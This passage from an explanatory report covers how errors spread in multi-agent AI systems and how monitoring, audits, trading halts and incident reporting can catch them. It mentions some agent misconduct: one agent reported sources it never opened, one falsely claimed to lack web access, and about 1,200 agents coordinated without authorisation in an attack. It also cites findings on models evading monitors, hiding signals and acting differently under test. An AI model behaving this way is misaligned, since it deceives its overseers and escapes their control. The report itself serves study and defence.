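| Checking after each step | Steps still wrong | Chain succeeds |
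|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 81.7% |
| One checker | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| Two independent checkers | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| One checker, shared blind spot | 1.1% | 89.5% |
| Two checkers, shared blind spot | 1.01% | 90.3% |
| Any number of checkers, shared blind spot | At least 1% | At most 90.4% |

The last row shows the same kind of limit as the correlation floor. A checker can also introduce errors. If the single checker without a blind spot changes 1% of the right answers it sees into wrong ones, the chain's success rate drops from 98% to about 89%.

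A checker only helps if its mistakes fall on different jobs from the agent's, but a chain of ten agents does better when their mistakes fall on the same jobs, because every step has to be right. If all ten agents fail on the same 2% of jobs and handle every other job correctly, the chain succeeds 98% of the time without a checker.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

The calculation assumes that any error ruins the result, but this is often false in real runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven popular agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

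Those rates come from tests of 2024–25 models on benchmark tasks. Systems in use probably fail less often, because a company would be unlikely to keep one that failed on most of its jobs. The rates also don't measure whether failures spread, because one agent working alone might have failed the same tasks. *AgentAsk* (2025) concludes from 824 logs that errors passed down a chain of agents are a root cause of failure, but the logs only record that an error came before a failure, not that it caused the failure.

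An uncorrected error in a log is weak evidence of a cascade. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used an AI judge to mark small errors in 1,828 runs, more than half of which came from Cemri and colleagues' collection. The judge found errors in 75% of failed runs and 54% of successful ones. Agents carried 23% of the errors in successful runs forward without fixing them, compared with 17% in failed runs.

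Huang and colleagues then ran something close to the cascade test. For each of seven set-ups, they took 50 failed runs, replaced a faulty step with a corrected one and let the agents continue from there. They also replayed the runs with the error left in, because agents can succeed on a second try by luck.

| System and task | Failures rescued, error left in | Failures rescued, error repaired |
|---|---|---|
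| MetaGPT, multiple-choice exam | 1% | 47% |
| MathChat, multiple-choice exam | 1% | 42% |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice exam | 8% | 36% |
| MathChat, olympiad mathematics | 28% | 51% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42% | 49% |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 3% | 8% |
| MrlX, web research | 10% | 6% |

In the first four set-ups, many failed runs would have succeeded without one particular error. In the other three, the difference was within the margin of error. Magentic-One and MrlX averaged about two errors per run, more than the others, so repairing one may have left another in place. The comparison with replayed runs is necessary because 42% of the failed school mathematics runs succeeded when replayed without a repair.

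The largest gains may come partly from a capable model's help rather than from removing errors. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrected steps, and on a multiple-choice question a correct step can nearly give away the answer. Replacing steps that contained no error would have separated the two explanations. The test also measures the final result, so the agent that failed later could be the same one that made the original mistake.

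### Putting faults in on purpose

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced 15 types of fault into three agent systems by changing instructions, rewriting agents' replies or misdirecting messages. They ran each system on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. A system's score is the share of tasks it still solved with the fault, out of those it had solved without it.

MetaGPT writes code in a pipeline, with each agent handing its work to the next. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, instead has an agent that judges each answer and can send it back for correction.

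| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent told to trust another blindly | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that loops like Table-Critic's neutralise over 40% of the faults that make pipelines collapse. The two systems did different work, though, and an error in a program may be harder to recover from than an error about a table. The vague tasks are also a poor test of whether failures spread. One fault replaced an instruction to sort by revenue with one to organise the data appropriately, and no team of agents could have worked out what the user wanted.

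The blind-trust result is more surprising. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer, then put errors into the answers. GPT-5 mostly obeyed and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the errors. A better model therefore doesn't protect against faulty instructions, and firms usually want a model that follows instructions well.

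*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared team structures more fairly by giving all of them the same 100 tasks. Over more than 29,000 runs, the researchers dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80% ended in failure, though that share depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Flat teams still completed 53% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%.

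Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the last handover, when one agent sends its evidence to the agent that verifies the work or makes the decision. When that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often, because the final agent could get the evidence another way. When faults occurred earlier, the structures' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. In matched runs, switching to a flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of failures, while switching to a different model fixed at most 4.5%.

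About a fifth of the failures produced no immediate warning, but this rose to 76% when part of a message went missing. A program will usually stop if it receives only seven of the ten fields it requires, but a language model can approve a report with three findings missing.

### The same error everywhere

In Zhou and colleagues' runs, recovery failed when one fault affected every way of getting the evidence. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse an error is when all the agents share it. The researchers tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a pipeline, a vote and a debate. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

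When a false fact reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the same error was in the material all the agents read, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with but still lost 21 to 33 points. In a vote or a debate, several correct agents can outweigh one that is misled, but they can't if all of them have read the same false fact.

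Most of the larger loss doesn't count as a cascade under the cascade test, because each agent encountered the error directly. So in this experiment, correlated error did several times as much harm as an error that had to spread. Part of the difference may come from where the error was placed, since an error in shared material always reaches the agent that gives the final answer, while an error elsewhere may not.

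Yu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a team's behaviour from that of its members. They measured how much of an error in each agent's input reappeared in its output, and combined these rates along the routes between agents. If one agent passes on 60% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 30% reaches the end. A second route would add its own share. The actual method tracks four kinds of error, so each agent has a grid of rates instead of a single rate.

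The predicted ranking of situations by how badly errors spread had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the routes. This is evidence that failures between agents can be foreseen from the agents themselves, at least in small teams with a fixed structure. But the method predicted the size of an effect less reliably than its rank. It also requires knowing the structure beforehand, and trading programs that meet in a market have no fixed structure to measure.

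### Teams that correct errors

Most errors in Huang and colleagues' runs did not spread far. The AI judge classed 37% of the 3,044 errors as trivial, and the agents responsible corrected or worked around another 35%. That left 876 errors for other agents to deal with. A manager agent stepped in for 298 of these, ordinary teammates repaired only 42, and the agents carried the remaining 536 forward. Teammates therefore helped much less than managers, though these figures rely on the AI judge's labels and many of the runs used models from 2024.

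Agents correct one another far more often when they are assigned to do so. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* added an inspector that reviews messages and a procedure that lets every agent challenge the others. These recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. Cemri and colleagues added a verification step, which improved success by 15.6%. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that networks of language-model agents tolerated faulty members better than networks of traditional software agents did.

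How well a team structure limits failures seems to depend on what it lets agents check. *On the Resilience* found that hierarchical teams lost the least performance from faulty members, 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In those hierarchical teams, the two agents below the manager could talk to each other and correct mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical teams nearly always failed, and their structure often left the deciding agent with only one source for its evidence. Firms therefore need to know more than whether a design is hierarchical before choosing it.

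Discussion can also make a team worse by removing the benefit of several opinions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the later agents in a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

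### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Software can produce a long chain of failures without any AI agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage at its Northern Virginia data centres that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives enough detail to trace how one fault led to the next.

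DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To connect to it, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. One automated process, the Planner, regularly writes plans for which machines the address should point to. Three copies of another process, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. That night, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

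1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newest plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that was now in use.

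This left the address empty, so nothing could open a new connection to DynamoDB. It also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS runs three Enactors so that the service can survive the loss of one, but the fault could happen only with at least two of them running. This is an example of Perrow's point that safety devices add interactions.

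Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but more than 80% of the outage was still to come. AWS also rents out virtual servers. The process that manages the physical machines behind them holds a lease on each machine and has to check in every few minutes to keep it. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the process couldn't start new virtual servers on machines without a lease.

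When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew all the leases, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them and went back in the queue. This can go on indefinitely. For example, if a manager handles 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes, a request that joins a queue of 10,000 will expire before the manager reaches it ten minutes later. It then has to be submitted again, so the manager is always busy but makes no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited new work and restarted some of the managing machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

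New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Another automated process, which checks servers and takes unhealthy ones out of service, tested some before their settings had arrived. Those servers failed, passed a little later and failed again. The repeated switching overloaded the checking process, which set off an automatic response that removed working capacity. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m.

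AWS's account makes it fairly clear that this was a cascade, in which the later failures would not have happened without the first fault, although nobody can rerun the night to confirm it. The leases expired because the checks needed DynamoDB, and the health checks failed because the network settings were late. Virtual servers that were already running before the outage stayed healthy, which also suggests that nothing else was wrong with them.

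Many of AWS's remedies reduce how much one process can affect another. AWS is limiting how much capacity the health checks can remove at once, and it will slow incoming work when queues grow long. It also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

### What AI agents add

The empty address caused errors at once, and engineers had traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. An AI agent's mistake may be in a fluent message that gives no sign of trouble. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how errors can seem more authoritative each time an agent relays them. If one agent writes that a bridge is probably passable and a second drops the "probably", a third may plan a route over it with no reason to doubt it.

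Agents can also depart from a fixed procedure, which could help or hurt. During the AWS outage, customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, and an agent might have switched to those copies when an ordinary program would have kept retrying. But if thousands of agents switched to the same region in the same minute, they could overload it. The experiments so far mostly involve small teams on short tasks, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

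### Agents with different owners

AWS engineers could end the cascade because the company owned every process in it. They could read all the records, restart machines and turn off a harmful automatic response. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, considers AI agents that are likewise all controlled by one organisation. It warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. The dangers it lists include errors that spread and grow, agents that fail alike because they use similar models, and agents that agree with one another instead of checking. It recommends testing agents together, first in simulations and then in stages with gradually increasing potential for harm.

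A year later, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that deal with other organisations' agents. It distinguishes systems under one owner, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open settings with no central authority, such as the public internet. An organisation loses some of its power to act alone at each boundary between these settings, and some failures cannot be controlled by any single organisation.

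A manufacturer's agent might order 5,000 brackets because a supplier's agent wrongly reported that the steel had passed inspection. If one company owned both agents, its engineers could read both records, correct the supplier's agent and rerun the order. The manufacturer can't do this with another company's agent, so it can't tell whether the false report was a mistake or a lie. It also can't apply the cascade test, which would require restarting both agents from the states they were in. The supplier has the missing records but may not want to share them, especially if the two companies disagree about compensation.

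In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each had their own documents, tools and instructions and acted for different people or organisations. They ran more than 2,500 trials with 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, across 488 scenarios that ranged from lawyers sharing work to buyers and sellers bargaining. The researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source on its own initiative. One lead agent filed a report that cited four outlets and no contradictions, though it had not opened any of the outlets.

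In another run, an agent said it had no web access because its browser was disabled, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying. Even when agents noticed a contradiction, they often didn't act on it. For example, a shopping agent read a merchant's claim that an item would be back in 18 days, saw a warehouse record that showed it in stock, and gave up on the purchase anyway. Agents did check claims when the procedure forced them to.

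Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the procedure includes checks. That is too strong as a general rule, because an unreliable agent does little harm if nothing depends on what it reports. They also didn't run the same tasks with all the agents under one owner, so the study can't show that agents check less when they deal with another owner's agents. An unchecked claim is more dangerous between owners, though, because the other side may gain from a false one.

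A problem between organisations can also start without one agent passing a mistake to another. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents coordinated without authorisation and some 700 of them attacked an outside company. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that the danger is real.

In the more ordinary case of the brackets, the manufacturer can protect itself without seeing the supplier's records. Its agent could get the certificate directly from the laboratory that inspected the steel and hold the order until the certificate arrives. This slows every order, and it works only if the laboratory's information doesn't also come from the supplier's agent.

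## What monitoring would detect

The manufacturer in the brackets example could protect itself because it knew which claim to doubt, but monitoring has to work before anyone knows that. Monitoring can cover one system, the links between systems, or a whole population, such as every trader in a market. Wider monitoring needs data from more owners, and those data tend to arrive later.

### Watching one system

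A system's owner already has its inputs and outputs and can check them the same day. In the refund example, staff who checked ten decisions in every batch would have missed an update that refused every customer with an accented letter in their name. The firm would have found the error overnight in its own log. Suppose these customers make 17 requests a day, ten of them valid. The firm normally refuses about 40% of requests, so it would refuse all 17 by chance about once in six million days.

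Somebody has to sort the log by accented letters to see this. A program could try thousands of such groupings every night and, with odds like these, raise very few false alarms. But it can only group customers by features the firm records.

Good results can also hide a problem. In Bainbridge's example, an automatic controller keeps a leaking tank full by pumping harder, so the operator should watch the pump as well as the water level. For an AI agent, a rising number of retries might be a similar warning sign.

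Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their orders in real time, generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, and have a kill switch that cancels all their open orders at once. The last stage of the 2010 plunge took half a second, so firms also need limits that work before anyone reads an alert. Alerts are useless if staff don't act on them, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

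Some monitors of AI agents read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that recent models more often escaped detection by a monitor that was given only their actions.

### Auditing a pricing program

A seller's own records can help show whether its program is keeping prices high, which is hard to judge from the prices alone. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). It measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that avoids price cuts because it fears retaliation will show regret, because a cut in any single round would have earned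 it more.

Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, use a simple market with two sellers, each with a cost of 2 per unit, which can be read as dollars. A seller charging p against a rival charging r sells 1,400 − 200p + 100r units. The competitive price is $6 and the monopoly price is $8.

If both sellers charge $8, each sells 600 units and earns $3,600 a round. A seller that cut its price to $6.50 while its rival stayed at $8 would sell 900 units and earn $4,050, so its regret from charging $8 is $450 a round. If both charge $6, neither could earn more by changing its price, so regret is zero.

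An auditor who doesn't know the demand formula can estimate regret from the seller's records:

1. In every round, the program records the probability it gave to each price, the price it actually charged and the number of units it sold. Suppose it charges $8 with a probability of 90% and $6.50 with a probability of 10%, while its rival always charges $8.
2. After 1,000 rounds, the auditor estimates what each price would have earned if the seller had used it throughout. About 100 rounds at $6.50 earned $405,000, and dividing by the probability of 0.1 gives $4.05 million. About 900 rounds at $8 earned $3.24 million, and dividing by 0.9 gives $3.6 million.
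3. For each price the seller used, the auditor calculates the gain from replacing it with the best alternative. Charging $6.50 in the 900 rounds at $8 would have earned another $405,000, an average of $405 over all 1,000 rounds.
4. The auditor may not know the seller's true cost, so she repeats the calculation for other plausible costs. The seller passes if its regret is close to zero at any of them.

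The auditor needs the recorded probabilities because a seller may know things the auditor doesn't. If the program gave $6.50 a higher probability on busy days, a simple average would make that price look better than it is. The auditor corrects for this by dividing each round's profit by the probability the program gave the price it chose in that round.

A pass doesn't prove that the seller competed. For a seller with a cost of $5, the most profitable reply to a rival charging $8 is to charge $8 too. So a seller with a cost of $2 could collude at $8 and still pass if the auditor accepts $5 as a plausible cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge this problem in a follow-up paper and suggest limiting the test to costs that are reasonable for the industry. A pass also doesn't mean that prices are low, since even the competitive price in this market is three times the cost. The auditor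 also has to trust that the seller recorded its probabilities honestly.

Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either, because a program that never learned that price cuts are profitable will also show regret. This helps customers, who pay the same high price whether a program punishes rivals or just learns badly. The test can catch both without anyone having to prove intent.

The audit is slow. A shop that changes its price once a day needs almost three years to collect 1,000 rounds, and if it tries the lower price only 1% of the time, the auditor gets ten observations of that price. The original test also requires the program to give every price some chance of being chosen, so sellers would have to keep experimenting. That might be useful in itself, since Wu and Zeevi found that continued experimentation pushes prices towards the competitive level. The test is still only a proposal,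 and a regulator would need a legal right to the records to use it.

### Following orders between firms

American regulators can see how a trading firm's orders for shares and options combine with everyone else's, which no firm can see for itself. They use a database called the consolidated audit trail, which tracks each order across exchanges and brokers, including any changes and cancellations.

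The SEC proposed the database on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the flash crash. At the time, regulators had to combine records from many sources, a process that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls cumbersome and prone to error. The exchanges didn't report that the database was fully in place until July 2024. It is now the only source that gives regulators order-level data across markets.

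The Consolidated Audit Trail would still be a poor tool for stopping a crash, because firms don't have to report a day's orders until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It also leaves out futures, so anyone investigating a crash like the one in 2010 would have to get the E-mini records separately. Even the sequence of events could be uncertain, because brokers' clocks may differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, ten times as long as the burst that caused almost half of the final drop in 2010.

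The database is also expensive. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown far more than expected. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the system (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Firms would report substantially the same information to the SEC or its chosen operator, and Congress, rather than the industry, would fund the system. The SEC expects to save more than $100 million a year. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

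Critics of the database also worry about privacy. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has already removed investors' names, addresses and years of birth, so regulators still use an older system when they need to know who traded.

An investigator looking for correlated programs needs to know which software chose each order, and mostly doesn't need those names. The audit trail doesn't identify the AI model behind a trade. If twenty firms sell in the same second, she can see that they sold together, but not whether they used the same model. European trade reports are a little more useful because they include a code for the algorithm that made the decision. But each firm assigns its own codes, so the codes won't show that two firms used the same model.

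### Following messages between agents

AI agents that deal with one another have no equivalent database. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes several measures that would help create one, including identifiers for agents and logs of what they do. An identifier could record who is responsible for an agent and which model and version it runs on, so an investigator could check whether agents that failed on the same day ran on the same model.

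Identifiers alone don't show whether an error spread between agents or several agents made it separately. The log also has to link each action to the messages and documents it was based on. Suppose three purchasing agents all record that a batch of steel passed inspection. If each entry links to the same faulty certificate, the agents shared a bad source. If the second agent's entry links to a message from the first, and the third agent's to a message from the second, the error probably spread.

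Each owner holds only its own agents' logs, so the links help only if owners use the same format and have agreed to share the records after a failure. Reid and colleagues identify gaps in agent identity standards and in methods for testing several agents together, and note that other safeguards depend on both. They also warn that agents could evade monitoring by hiding signals in ordinary messages, or that their communication could drift until people can no longer follow it. Even a complete log would then be of little use, because it would not show what the messages meant to the agents.

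The law requires some logs, but it doesn't require shared ones. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs in high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and consumer credit, and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading or shopping agents.

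Organisations can test their logs and alerts by introducing faults on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random, so that engineers discover weaknesses while they are at work and ready to fix them. The experiments on agent teams described earlier used planted faults to see whether a team could finish its task. A drill can use them to measure how quickly the people and monitors around the team notice a fault. For example, a manufacturer could feed its purchasing agent a false inspection report, then measure how long a person or monitor takes to flag it and how many orders go out in the meantime.

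Drills across several firms are harder to arrange. EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years, but each test usually covers one firm. Breeden thinks authorities should assume that simultaneous disruption at several firms has become more likely, and should improve their tools for testing its effects. The Bank of England has run stress simulations with several rounds, in which firms learn what others did and respond. A simulation is safer than planting a fault in a live market, because the fault could move prices.

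### Warnings before a crash

Regulators would prefer a warning that comes before prices fall. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, to provide one. It measures how one-sided trading has become. If nearly everyone is selling, the dealers who buy from them are probably losing money and may soon stop trading.

To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume, typically a fiftieth of an average day's trading. A busy market fills its buckets faster, so the measure updates more often when more is happening. The analyst then estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers who were in a hurry and how much from sellers who were. With n buckets of volume V, and B and S for the estimated buying and selling in each:

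VPIN = Σ|B − S| / (nV)

A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 bought and 300 sold has an imbalance of 400, or 40%. If each of the last 50 buckets has the same imbalance, VPIN is 0.4.

The measure's weak point is its estimate of buying and selling, which a later version infers from price changes. If the price rises by half its usual variation over a short interval, the method counts 69% of the trading as buying. If the price falls by twice its usual variation, it counts 98% as selling. So a sharp fall looks like one-sided selling even if the analyst knows nothing about who was in a hurry to trade.

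Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was unusually high more than an hour before the 2010 crash and reached a record just before it. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found instead that the measure peaked after the crash, predicted short-term volatility poorly, and owed most of its predictive power to a mechanical link with trading intensity. In a later paper, they used exchange records of the best offers to classify the trades almost perfectly, and the resulting measure moved in the opposite direction. Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had misapplied VPIN, which they see as a measure of one-sided trading, not a forecast of volatility.

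For regulators, Andersen and Bondarenko have the better case. A warning system should at least beat simpler signals, such as trading volume and recent volatility, and its alarm shouldn't depend on how an analyst sorts the trades. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory did reduce VPIN's false alarms to about 7% on roughly a hundred futures contracts. But they had tried some 16,000 combinations of settings, and the best of so many will usually do worse on later data than it did in the test. They were also looking for unusual volatility, which is much more common than a flash crash.

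Rare events are hard for any warning system to predict. Suppose a flash crash happens on one trading day in 1,000, and an alarm goes off before 90% of crashes but also on 5% of ordinary days. Then only about one alarm in 57 comes before a crash. A regulator couldn't halt trading each time, and if she published the alarm, dealers might withdraw from the market and help cause the crash.

### Halts and kill switches

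An automatic halt needs much less information because it responds to the price fall, whatever the cause. The main American rule, in its current form since 2013, uses the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. In 2010, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the crash didn't reach. The newer rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

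Under a separate rule, the price of an individual share in most large companies may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The rule would have prevented trades like the one-cent sale of Accenture shares.

Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Dealers struggled to value funds when some of the shares those funds held weren't trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that investors who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. On 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators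 suspended the rule that evening.

In 2026, the Bank of England discussed more targeted measures. Breeden said the question had widened from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can "observe and contain" what the models do. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

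A switch that stops only AI agents could help or hurt, depending on whether they were mainly selling or buying. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 contracts and buy 800. If AI agents account for 500 of the sales and 100 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 500 sales and 700 purchases, which removes the downward pressure on the price. If they account for 300 of the sales and 500 of the purchases, stopping them leaves 700 sales and 300 purchases, which doubles the shortage of buyers. Brogaard and colleagues found that fast traders can be on either side, depending on how many stocks' prices are moving.

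To use such a switch well, an authority would need to know within seconds which orders came from AI agents and whether they were to buy or sell. No American or European database provides that. A general halt is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to identify which program caused the problem. The kill switch makes more sense inside a firm, where the owner knows which program is causing the problem. Even there, cancelling a program's open orders leaves the firm holding what the program has already bought, so the firm also needs a plan for those holdings.

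### Screening prices for cartels

Competition authorities can look for collusion without access to anyone's software. A variance screen flags unusually steady prices, on the reasoning that cartel members find it hard to renegotiate each time costs change and so tend to leave prices alone.

Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Luke Froeb and colleagues tested this idea in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), using the prices that the US military paid for frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16%, while the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. The screen uses the standard deviation as a share of the average, which rose to more than 3.5 times its earlier level.

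A search of petrol prices around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002 found no groups of stations with unusually steady prices. Stations could still have colluded in ways that didn't produce this pattern.

The screen suits markets where prices are public, and it can cover thousands of sellers cheaply. But steady costs also produce steady prices, so a positive result is only a reason to investigate. Software also makes it much easier for a cartel to change its prices. A program can adjust prices to follow the oil price several times a day while keeping the same excess margin, so prices vary as much as they would under competition. An authority could screen the margin over wholesale cost instead, if it has good data on costs.

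In Lee's simulated markets, the screen would probably flag the Gemini and Claude sellers, whose high prices settled in every run, but miss the GPT sellers, whose prices rarely settled.

### Measuring correlation before deployment

Screens, audit trails and halts all depend on something happening first. A regulator can also measure how alike systems are before firms use them, by running them on the same test cases and comparing their errors.

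Suppose two hiring models each get 5% of 1,000 test cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on two or three cases. At a correlation of 0.2 they would share about 12 errors, and at 0.5 about 26. A thousand cases are enough to distinguish these levels of correlation, but a hundred aren't, because even at 0.2 the models would share only about one error. For answers on a continuous scale, such as how many shares to buy, fewer cases are needed. With the 64 scenarios that Ross and colleagues used, a measured correlation of 0.5 for one pair of models is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7.

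Monitors also need to test models with the instructions and data that firms add, because these can change how alike the results are. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, suggest that competition authorities simulate markets of AI sellers to learn when prices rise. Their simulated sellers kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so, and results differed between English and Portuguese. An authority that tests only in English could therefore miss a problem in its own market. BIS and its partners want Project Logos to give central banks a reusable environment for similar tests of AI portfolio managers.

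The main weakness of these tests is that ordinary scenarios can miss correlations that appear only under stress. Trading firms, for example, can seem to act fairly independently until several prices fall at once. The tests therefore have to include stressful cases, but nobody can be sure of having thought of the right ones. Breeden also mentions evidence that some models behave differently when tested. Each test applies to only one version of a model, so its results can be out of date after the next update.

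Authorities can also count how many firms depend on the same supplier. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and regulators used these to name 19 critical suppliers that November. A register can show that forty banks depend on one cloud company. To judge whether forty trading agents would sell on the same morning, authorities need to know what firms hold and how they trade. The Bank of England noted in November 2026 that hedge funds were using a lot of borrowed money for similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts had told it that funds cutting their positions had helped push up French bond yields. Authorities can detect such similarity before a crisis, whether people or programs chose the trades.

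### Reporting incidents

Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's failure, provided the reports reach someone who can compare them. Several laws now require them:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU law on financial firms' technology, since January 2025 | Financial firms, after a major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of discovering it |
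| EU code of practice for the most capable AI models | Developers that signed the code, after a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

These rules work best for large, obvious failures at a single organisation. The update that makes the model refuse customers with accented names would not count as a major incident at any firm, because each would wrongly refuse only about ten people a day and might never notice. If fifty firms used the same model, together they would wrongly refuse 500 people a day, but no one would receive reports from all of them to compare.

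An authority could lower the threshold, but it would then get many more useless reports. It would probably do better to collect brief, standard records of small failures, with the model, version, time and kind of error. A program could then search for clusters, such as a sudden rise in wrongful refusals among firms that installed the same update. Firms have a reason not to volunteer these records, because customers could use them in claims. American aviation has a similar problem, so pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them.

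### Monitors that share a blind spot

Organisations often respond to a missed failure by adding another monitor, but this helps less when the monitors tend to make the same errors. Suppose ten monitors each score how suspicious an event is, and their scores are averaged. The average has 10% of one monitor's error variance if their errors are independent, but 55% if every pair of monitors has an error correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more monitors can't reduce the variance below 50%.

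Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor on detection for monitors that watch a group of AI agents. They also argue that some failures leave no trace in anything the monitors measure, so adding more monitors or better ones of the same kind will not help. Their model includes a condition on how often monitors have to check, because a monitor that checks once a minute can miss a fault that lasts twenty seconds.

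The paper also proves that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at all. But this result depends mainly on the assumption that no review can intercept the harmful action in time. If a bank holds large payments for an hour before sending them, a monitor has time to stop a bad one. For actions that can't be delayed, the result is more convincing and is a good reason to remove the ability to take them.

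Monitors are more independent if they use different evidence. A second language model that reads the same messages as the first may repeat an error that counting the boxes in the warehouse would reveal. In the Equifax case, a separate program that recalculated a few hundred scores each night from the raw files would have immediately produced different scores from the faulty server's, as long as nobody had copied the faulty code into it. This kind of check can be much simpler than the system it monitors.

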